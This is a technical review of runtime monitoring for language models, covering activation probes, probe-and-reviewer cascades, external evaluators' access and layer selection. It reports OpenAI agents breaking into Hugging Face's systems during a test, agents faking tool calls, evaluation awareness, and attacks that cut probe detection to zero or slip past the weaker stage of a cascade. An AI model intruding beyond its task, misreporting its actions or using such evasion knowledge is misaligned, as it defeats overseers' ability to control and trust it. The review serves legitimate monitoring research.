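Random sampling is good enough for some faults. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, wanted to catch silent corruption in a compressed key-value cache. If *B* of *M* cache slots are corrupt and a monitor checks *r* random slots per round, the chance that it misses all of them for *n* rounds is

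(1 − *B*/*M*)^(*rn*).

With 1% of the slots corrupt and 50 checks per round, ten rounds bring the chance of missing the corruption below 1%. This assumes that the corruption persists from round to round. A single dangerous request does not persist, so a service that samples one request in ten will miss about nine in ten dangerous requests. Where continuous reading is necessary, Wei and colleagues offer a more modest option, a probe that reads one layer from inside the CUDA graph. They could not distinguish its overhead from the ordinary variation between runs.

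### Tools built on vLLM

vLLM's own extraction feature grew out of speculative decoding, a technique in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had code to pass these along. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains how the feature uses this route. A dummy draft model receives the hidden states of the chosen layers and, instead of proposing anything, stores them in a key-value cache of its own, from which a connector writes them to disk. The files are large. Four layers of Qwen3-8B make 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens.

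The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction feature saved states only for prompt tokens and held up the engine while it wrote them. According to the later manual page, *Hidden State Extraction*, users can now also request states for output tokens, and background threads write the files. This removes the limitation that mattered most for safety monitoring, but the feature still produces files for later analysis rather than live scores.

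vLLM Hook, IBM's plug-in, captures the residual stream or the queries and keys, and can restrict itself to the last token of the prompt. In that mode, says IBM's *vLLM.hook*, the delay doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. *vLLM-Lens*, the UK AI Security Institute's plug-in, copies the residual stream to the host's main memory, compresses it without loss, and returns it with the finished answer.

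The published figures for these tools are hard to compare. Those for vLLM's own feature come from a rival, ProjectDMX, whose *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* tested prefill with Qwen3-4B on one A100.

| Tool | Reported cost | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's extraction | 20.4–41.7% less prefill throughput | ProjectDMX |
| DMI-Lib | 2.4–14.0% less prefill throughput | ProjectDMX |
| vLLM Hook, early version | First token after 152–252 ms instead of 12–34 ms | Yu and colleagues |
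| vLLM Hook, version 1 | "Small" in decode, no figure given | Ko and colleagues |
| *vLLM-Lens* | About 20% slower than plain vLLM | Its developers |

Losing 41.7% of throughput means the same work takes 72% longer, so overhead looks smaller when reported as lost throughput than as added time. The *vLLM-Lens* figure of 20% is for copying one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. That is very little data, so most of the overhead probably comes from disrupting the serving path.

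Tool developers ran every test in this table, and some of their accounts conflict. Yu and colleagues found vLLM Hook unusable even at one request a second, because each hook made the GPU wait for a copy and prevented the replay of CUDA graphs. But they tested an early version, and their result doesn't apply to version 1, which keeps the graphs by default. An independent test of the new version would be useful.

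IBM objects that vLLM's own feature leaves less memory for the key-value cache because it has to load a draft model. Schmitt-Ulms says the draft model is only a dummy, but the stored hidden states do take up GPU memory, so IBM is right that less is left for the cache. Schmitt-Ulms also lists chunked prefill, which splits long prompts so that they don't hold up other users, among the optimisations the feature preserves. But according to the later manual page, users must switch chunked prefill off. The manual is the better guide for anyone planning to use the feature, and other users are likely to face some delay when long prompts arrive.

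ProjectDMX's own numbers also need some caution. It reports that DMI-Lib captured about 13 times as much data per token as vLLM's feature, at 23,995 tokens a second. vLLM's feature saves Qwen3-4B's residual stream of 2,560 numbers 37 times per token, which is about 190 KB. Thirteen times that, at the reported speed, is about 59 GB a second, nearly twice what an A100's connection to its host can carry. Either the run ended before the buffer filled, or the test mostly measured copying within the GPU. The overload experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which even a small set of hooks added 12.9–31.6% overhead in prefill, is probably a better guide to long runs.

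NNsight's overhead looks larger when the baseline is a faster engine. Yu and colleagues compared it with Hugging Face's software and found that it added 54–71% with hundreds of hooks. Blum and colleagues compared it with vLLM at full speed and found that using it to change a single layer added 154% to the time between tokens. *vLLM-Lens* reports that its plug-in was 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version, but that a newer NNsight, still in development, matched it on one GPU.

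### Probes compared with separate classifiers

A provider can block dangerous requests without reading internal states by running a second model that classifies the same text. Anthropic took this approach in its Constitutional Classifiers, where using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the model by about 25%. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, examines how much of this cost a provider could save by reusing activations that the guarded model already computes.

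The researchers trained every classifier on the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons. The test set included 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers from Claude 3.5 models, a newer series than the Claude 3 models in this study. For comparison, the researchers trained separate classifiers of several sizes, which took 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute to run as the guarded model. They scored each method by how many harmful prompts it caught while flagging between 0.1% and 10% of the harmless ones, because a classifier that flags more harmless prompts than that is of little use in a product.

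| Method | Illustrative cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with scores smoothed over neighbouring tokens | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Copy of the guarded model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | About equal to the 25% classifier |

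The smoothed probe thus performs as well as a classifier that uses at least twenty times as much compute, probably because it can use the large model's internal representations of the text and a small classifier can't. Anthropic did not disclose the architecture of its models, so the compute figures in the table are rough illustrations, and the 0.1% for a probe looks like a generous estimate compared with the worked example above.

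Probes also save time and memory. The smoothed probe's score is ready as soon as the model has read the prompt. When the monitor checks the answer, a probe can score each token as the model produces it, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one further pass of its own. Anthropic has since built probes that score the exchange as it unfolds (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a serving model with probes needed 6.5–7.0 GB of memory in total, against 8.0–22.8 GB for the same model with a separate guard in front of it. Even the most elaborate probe was more than twice as fast as the smallest guard.

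Cunningham and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who knew about it. Their human attackers had been working against other classifiers on other models. They point out that a probe might do worse under direct attack, partly because it sits inside the model the attacker is manipulating. A separate classifier at least has its own weights. Until someone runs that test, the detection results support using a probe alongside another check more than they support using one alone.

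### Cascades

The usual way to combine the two is a cascade, in which a cheap check on every request decides which ones go to an expensive reviewer. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on finding objects in images, where a cheap first stage threw out most of the candidates. The expected cost per request is

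expected cost = probe cost + share referred × reviewer cost.

Suppose the probe costs 0.1% of the guarded model's own computation, the reviewer is as large as the guarded model and so costs 100%, and the probe refers 5% of requests. Then

0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%,

about a twentieth of the cost of reviewing everything. If the probe referred only 1%, the total would be 1.1%. Making the probe itself twice as cheap would save just 0.05 percentage points, so it is well worth paying more for a probe that refers fewer harmless requests.

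Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula but calculate the share over harmless requests only, since they assume that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. With their largest model as the reviewer, the best cascades cut computation by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in detection. Some cascades did slightly better than the reviewer alone, because the probe and the reviewer make different mistakes and the probe cleared some harmless prompts that the reviewer would have flagged.

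A cascade also lets the operator set the probe's threshold much lower than would be acceptable if the probe made the final decision. If the probe refers 5% of harmless requests, a second model reviews 50,000 out of every million. Blocking that many harmless requests would be unacceptable, but reviewing them only delays them briefly.

The formula does not account for harmful requests that the cascade misses. If the probe refers 95 of 100 harmful requests and the reviewer identifies 90% of those, the cascade catches about 86, and improving the reviewer cannot raise that above 95. An attacker needs to get past only the weaker of the two checks, because the reviewer receives only the requests that the probe refers. Sending the reviewer a random sample of cleared requests would let the operator roughly estimate how often the probe clears harmful ones. In the example, a 1% sample would add about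 one percentage point to the cost.

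## Who can place an observation point

Whoever runs a model can attach a hook to it, and everyone else depends on what the operator provides. Access for monitoring has five levels.

| Grade | What it allows | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Reading prompts and answers, sometimes the chain of thought | A customer of a closed model |
| Output scores | Also reading how likely other tokens were | A customer, if the interface returns scores |
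| Selected activations | Reading vectors at places the host offers, usually for one's own prompts | A researcher using a remote service |
| Weights | Reading any activation on one's own machine, for any text one has | Anyone, if the model is open |
| Live serving system | Reading real users' requests in time to stop an answer | The company that runs the model |

Even output scores can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, and its first token determines whether it refuses. An evaluator who can see the output scores can read the 1% chance of compliance from a single run. Without them, the evaluator would have to send the request about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the model comply at least once, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

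The usual names for these grades are ambiguous. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for limited access to a model's internals, such as output scores or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of tool calls, without any internals. A contract for grey-box access should therefore list the values it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs and internal documents, which an auditor may need at any grade.

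### Weights without the deployment

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant on an open Llama model, and a researcher downloads the same weights. The researcher can read every activation for any text they type in, but they don't have the bank's conversations. A customer's copy of a conversation would not be enough to reproduce the activations, which also depend on the bank's system prompt, any documents the software retrieved, and any further training the bank gave the model. Someone with all of this could recompute the activations, but only after the customer had received the answer.

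Using the weights also requires hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimate that loading a 530-billion-parameter model takes about 1 TB of memory, or at least thirteen GPUs with 80 GB each. An outsider with the weights can still help the bank by training a probe and handing it over. The bank then has to install it and decide who sees the scores.

A company that rents a closed model has the opposite problem, because it has the conversations but not the model. Its agent software sends a prompt over the internet, and the provider's computers run the model and send back text. The company can copy the prompt, the answer, every tool call and every retrieved document. It cannot access the activations, which exist briefly in the provider's GPU memory.

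Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the consequences with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant, built on a rented model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check whether someone corrupted its document store or hid instructions in a message, but only the provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator who arrives later can see inputs and outputs but needs the provider's help to see anything more, and there is no standard procedure for that help. Even the inputs and outputs may be hard to collect, because, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, a bank willing to pay for complete logs would find the data spread among parties that don't share it.

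A partial substitute for reading a closed model's activations is to run a smaller open model on the same text and read its activations instead. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) calls this a "sidecar". It could work for detecting properties of the text itself, such as a hidden instruction in a web page. It gives much weaker evidence about whether the closed model is lying, because the smaller model did not produce the answer and may represent it differently.

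### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers get activations from large open models without holding the weights. It runs plans that researchers write with NNsight. Adding `remote=True` to the code sends a plan to NDIF instead of running it locally. NNsight converts the plan to a text format and sends it with the prompt. NDIF passes both to a machine that already has the requested model in memory. That machine rebuilds the plan and runs it with the model. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked with `save`.

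Several users can share one copy of a model this way. A researcher can also keep intermediate results on the host between runs and train a probe there, which avoids very large transfers. For the 80-layer model in the earlier example, the residual stream for a million tokens would take about 1.3 TB, whereas a finished linear probe for one layer is about 16 KB.

Researchers who use NDIF run their own prompts on NDIF's copy of a model, so they can't observe anyone else's deployment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think the design is also suitable for commercial use. A company that adopted it for a closed model would have to restrict what a plan could save, because code that can read a layer's output may also be able to copy the layer's weights. For instance, the company could accept an outsider's probe and return only the scores.

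### Reasons for withholding activations

User privacy is a serious reason to restrict who can place an observation point, because activations can reveal the text. Anyone with GPT-2's lookup tables for tokens and positions can work out a token from the first vector in its residual stream. Later vectors mix in information from other tokens, but someone with the weights could still recover the text by trial. Because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, they could start at the first position, try each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries, keep the one whose activation matches, and move on to the next position. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would take at most about 50 million trials. This method works only if different tokens produce vectors that are still distinguishable after rounding, which seems likely at most layers. A company should therefore protect stored activations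 as carefully as the conversations they came from.

This objection barely applies to an evaluator who uses their own prompts, because no user's text is involved. For live traffic, the company can run the probe itself and release scores or totals, which reveal far less. Charnock and colleagues also suggest secure enclaves, which are protected hardware where a program can process data without showing it to the program's users, but they caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations.

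Companies also want to protect the model. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and others showing that output scores can expose a model's size and architecture. Part of the reason can be seen in GPT-2, whose list of scores is the product *Wh* of a fixed matrix *W* and the final vector *h* of 768 numbers. Whatever the prompt, the list is a combination of the same 768 columns of *W*. Someone who collects 1,000 complete lists will find that at most 768 of them are independent, and that number is the width of the residual stream. Many interfaces report scores as log-probabilities, which subtract a single constant from every score in a list and so raise the count by at most one. With access to activations, one can find the width by counting the numbers in a single vector.

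More access could help someone copy the model or get around its safeguards. Henry cites experiments in which attackers who had access to a probe, or control over training, reduced the share of cases the probe caught to zero. These results are a good reason to keep a deployed probe secret from users, but a weaker reason to refuse an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that return internal values without the weights, accounts that expire automatically, and access limited to what each evaluator's task requires. They acknowledge that evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another, which expiring accounts would not prevent.

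The remaining objection is the engineering burden. Someone has to build the interface, check its security and answer the evaluators' questions, and the hooks may slow the model down. An evaluator can work on a separate copy so that customers don't notice the slowdown, but the copy occupies GPUs. Charnock and colleagues propose common standards and a dedicated contact person to save staff time. They conclude that companies can probably handle both the security risks and the workload, largely because other industries already manage outside inspections. This is a reasonable argument for trying such access, though practices that work for bank records may not stop someone from reconstructing a model.

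### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI. They describe their access in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

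They spent six days on the premises over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They could ask for more data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, an internal model they call HPIM. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted HPIM and that its own researchers could not use it either.

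The investigators had an exceptional amount of text but less access to the main model than METR had in an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies let METR use their most capable internal models and see the raw chains of thought.

Someone with both the transcripts and HPIM's weights could in principle have recomputed the activations wherever the transcripts were complete, but the investigators had only the transcripts. Henry searched their 91-page report and did not find the words "activation" or "interpretability". Internal readings might still not have explained the attack. Henry quotes Google DeepMind researchers who find that most current interpretability techniques struggle with long chains of thought and agents in complex environments, and many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

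The investigators relied on OpenAI for data, which initially left gaps. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted the limits of this set, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the records were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also found that agents had faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests. An outsider would want a record that the agents had not written themselves, and activations could have provided one.

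OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. METR states that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free model access for the analysis. It also acknowledges that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. METR stands by its findings, but its admission shows that a company's freedom to refuse access next time can influence how investigators write their reports.

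### Embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine models during training and testing. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators.

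Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the team's six members have company laptops and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. If those teams can read activations, METR probably can too. Anthropic cannot block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can therefore let the evaluators see this material and still protect users and the model when METR publishes.

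OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the resources on offer include source code, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting neural networks, will analyse models during training runs, so its work is the most likely to involve activations. That work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

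The other two assessments have clear limits on time and subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months at OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to subvert their own training or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

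In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can request conversations with staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September pledge. The published terms support his conclusion, since they end access after six weeks and an employee's access usually lasts longer. The restriction on conversations matters for monitoring because evaluators need to learn which models and internal systems exist before they can ask to read them.

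### The Commission's powers

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model without being invited, either to check compliance when the documents a company has supplied are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and the company faces fines if it refuses.

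The detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go much further. Access may extend to weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the company's employees can use. It may also include "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". A hook does this, so the wording seems to cover both reading and changing activations. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of what the inspectors do, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. But the access has to suit the purpose of a particular evaluation, so the rules don't provide for a permanent monitor on every company's servers.

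When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the company over at least the previous twelve months. This could make it harder to appoint evaluators who have just worked inside a laboratory, though they are among the people best prepared for the job.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. In a non-binding proposal, Charnock and colleagues suggest that text-only access may be enough for a minor update, while a model with a large jump in capabilities may require access to activations and weights.

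The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests for information to 29 August. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that information requests always come first and investigations may follow. She also says the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

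It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes during internal testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that experts doubt it, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official thinks the Act could apply if the escape affects the EU market. HPIM was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the Commission might have to establish that the Act applies before it could inspect a similar model.

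## Choosing the layer

A team with access to a model's activations still has to decide which layer to read. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model offers 80 successive versions of the residual stream, and a property that a probe reads easily from one of them can be hard to read from another. No theory predicts the best layer reliably, so teams usually run a layer sweep:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as requests that do and don't ask for help with a weapon, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
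2. Run the model on every example and store the residual stream after each layer.
3. Train one probe per layer on the training set.
4. Score all the probes on the validation set and fix the layer whose probe does best.
5. Score that one probe on the test set.

Storage is rarely a problem, since one vector per layer for 3,000 examples takes about 4 GB in such a model. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

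The division in step 1 needs care. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, trained probes at OpenAI to tell whether a version of GPT-4o had answered a factual question correctly. They sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. A probe trained on some of the answers to a question could therefore have scored well on the others just by recognising the question. To prevent this, they kept all the answers to each question on the same side of the split.

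### Why middle layers often win

The residual stream starts out as little more than the token's identity, so a probe on an early layer has almost no context. By the last layer, the stream has to produce the scores for the next token, and information irrelevant to that token may have become harder to read. In the middle layers, the model has gathered information from the whole text but has not yet narrowed it down to one word. This account is plausible but unproven. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists several related hypotheses, including that middle layers compress redundant information while keeping the structure a task needs.

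There is good evidence that intermediate layers often give better results than the final one. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as how often people use them and how pleasant they sound. By their main measure, the final layer was never the best. Scores for word frequency peaked in earlier layers than scores for emotional properties. But when the words appeared in sentences, large parts of the network reached 80–90% of the best score, so the exact layer often made little difference. On a set of multilingual text tasks, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found the best results around 70% of the way through Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

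Probes can read some properties well before the middle of the network. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that probes identified a text's language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the embedding. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) looked for spelling information in 16 models and found that most of what their probes could read about a word's last letter was already in the token embedding. When prompted for the letter, the models also showed a second signal at the token position where they were about to answer. This signal was strongest in the second half of the network and grew with model size. The best layer can therefore depend on the prompt and the token as well as the property.

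Other information is easiest to read in later layers. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal state at the last token before the answer to predict whether the model would make a harmful tool call. They swept the layers and chose the 19th of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, the 27th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and the 79th of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B.

A sweep can also select a layer where the probe scores well just by detecting suspicious words. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) describes probes for harmful instructions in models that control robots. When the search included every layer, it selected the input end of both robot models, where AUROC was 0.96 to 1.00. A probe on the token embeddings can do little more than detect suspicious words. Setting a minimum layer prevents this choice, but it doesn't fix data in which the words alone reveal the label.

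Easy data can also make every layer look good. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found scores near 1.0 at most layers, so it used the layer nearest the middle among those within 0.005 of the best. When it then compared each attack with a matching conversation that contained no attack, the standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87. A sweep on such matched pairs would be a better guide to which layer to use.

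### High-stakes requests and layer 31

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, in which the text indicates that the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. A complaint about dangerous negligence on a construction site counts as high-stakes, but an argument about where to have dinner does not.

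GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Its first attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write requests about them in varying tones, lengths and languages. They discarded examples whose stakes GPT-4o had rated between 4 and 7 out of 10, and used a simple word-based classifier to remove examples whose stakes were obvious from single words.

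The researchers chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation on this synthetic data. They divided the examples into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They used layer 31 of 80, which came from an earlier run of the experiment, although the curve in their appendix peaks at layer 30. The difference is small and probably had little effect on their results, since neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream.

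The researchers did not use the six test sets to choose the layer. These sets included chatbot conversations, medical records, and prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. On these unseen sets, the best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the researchers had trained for the same task. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

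The researchers estimate that their main probe takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter monitor takes about 16 billion, a million times as many. The estimate does not count the computation that produced the activations the probe reuses. A cascade that consulted the trained 8-billion-parameter monitor only for the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain performed about as well as using that monitor for every case.

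The 43% is too low for a probe used alone, and false alarms would be a bigger problem in real traffic than in the test sets, where half the examples were high-stakes. If one request in 1,000 were high-stakes, then among a million requests the probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and 9,990 of the others, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases from the test sets, which a live service can't do. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to match GPT-4o's labels rather than detect high stakes, although the researchers' own manual labels largely agreed with GPT-4o's. The probe also made some crude errors. For example, it flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the "emergency exit doors" but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".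 Training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it noticeably.

### Evaluation awareness and prompted probes

A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave differently when tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for this ability in the same Llama model. They used six sets of contrasting examples. For each set, they computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at every one of the 80 layers and used it as a probe direction, for 480 probes in total. They then kept the layer with the best AUROC for each set, measured on one public collection of test and deployment prompts.

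Four of the six winners came from layers 23 and 24, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.83. Another came from layer 71, with an AUROC of only 0.64. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as further evidence that earlier layers represent the distinction more clearly, but layer 71 was the best of all 80 layers for that set of examples. Weak training examples are a more likely explanation for the low score.

Tillman and Mossing found their best layer much later, at about 75% of the depth. They compared how well three kinds of probe detected harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The plain probe read the last token of the text. The prompted probe added a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, then read the activation from which the model would have produced its answer. The third probe used the highest value that each feature of a sparse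 autoencoder reached in the text.

Prompted probes generally did best when labelled examples were scarce. With plenty of examples, autoencoder probes were about as good on most tasks. Asking the model for a yes or no was a strong alternative when there was little training data, but prompted, autoencoder and plain probes were all much better at detecting wrong answers. Prompted probes trained on English still did well on other languages, while autoencoder probes did worse than plain ones. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the model gather information about the topic into the last token. For monitoring, they recommend prompted probes where extra computation is available during use, autoencoder probes where it is available only beforehand, and plain probes where it is available at neither stage.

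The extra computation can be large. OpenAI's version rewrites the conversation as plain text before adding the question, so the model has to process everything a second time. Putting the question at the end lets several questions share that processing. With a 2,000-token conversation and ten 50-token questions, the model processes 2,500 tokens, compared with 20,500 if each question came first. The question also reveals what the monitor is looking for, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a deceptive model might react to it. A plain probe avoids that risk because it adds no text.

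| Property | Model | Best or chosen layer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness (Nguyen and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | 23 or 24 of 80 for four of six training sets |
| High stakes (McKenzie and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 |
| Four classification tasks (Tillman and Mossing) | GPT-4o | About 75% of the depth |
| A coming harmful tool call (Bonás and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B | 79th of 80 |

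Three of these results come from Llama models of the same shape, so size can't explain the spread. The studies differ in the property, the tokens and the data, and any of these could matter. A published layer number is therefore a reasonable place to start a search, but it doesn't replace the search.

### How much the winning score exaggerates

Picking the best of many scores introduces selection bias. Suppose all 80 layers were equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score had an independent standard error of 0.02. Some layers would score above 0.80 by luck, and the sweep would pick the luckiest. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would look too good by

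2.43 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05,

and the team would report about 0.85.

In practice the scores are correlated. Every probe faces the same validation examples, and neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so a confusing example tends to lower many scores at once. An error common to all layers can't favour one of them. If the errors at any two layers have correlation *ρ*, the excess shrinks to

2.43 × 0.02 × √(1 − *ρ*),

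which is about 0.015 for *ρ* = 0.9. Acharya and colleagues measured the excess on their own probes, choosing among 12 layers per model, and found between 0.001 and 0.019 depending on the task.

A fresh test set removes the bias, because the luck that helped a layer score highest on the validation set does not carry over to new examples. The new score still has an error, but it is no more likely to be too high than too low. This works only if the team doesn't choose another layer after a disappointing result, since the test set would then have become part of the selection. Where data are scarce, a team can divide the examples into parts and, for each part, choose the layer using only the others, as Acharya and colleagues did.

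Nguyen and colleagues chose their layers on the same prompts that gave their headline scores, so 0.83 is probably somewhat high. As a control, they tried random directions at the layer of the probe they used for their later experiments. These scored 0.517, compared with 0.816 for the probe. The control is a little too lenient, because they didn't pick the best of 80 random directions, but selection bias is very unlikely to account for a gap of 0.3. Selection bias matters more when scores are close. If the best of 80 probes beats a single text classifier by 0.02, the lead could be luck. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which also chose layers on test data, presents its best score as a description of the sweep, without claiming that it measures how well the selection procedure works.

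Having too few positive examples can harm layer selection more than comparing too many layers. Bonás and colleagues used separate groups of scenarios for training, layer selection and the final test, which is good practice. But Qwen3.5-9B produced only two harmful tool calls among the 2,560 responses used to select its layer, both in closely related scenarios. The winning probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless cases) of 96.9%, and missing one of those two calls would have lowered it by about 25 points. The researchers call this choice less reliable and warn that their confidence intervals don't account for having picked the best layer.

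### Decodable and used information

Information is decodable at a layer if a probe can predict it from the activations there on new examples. The model uses the information at that layer if the information affects later computation and, through that, the output. Information can be decodable without being used. For example, a probe can detect at almost any layer whether a question is in French or English, but the answer to whether 17 is prime should be the same in both languages.

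A control task checks whether a probe's score reflects the property. The researcher shuffles the labels and trains the same kind of probe again. If it still scores well, something other than the property must be raising the score, such as near-copies of training examples in the test data. Tikhomirova and Wulff subtract the shuffled result from the real one and call the difference selectivity. Acharya and colleagues instead compared their probes with predictors given only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contained. A last-letter signal had seemed to remain at the end of a sentence that didn't include the question, but it disappeared against this stricter baseline.

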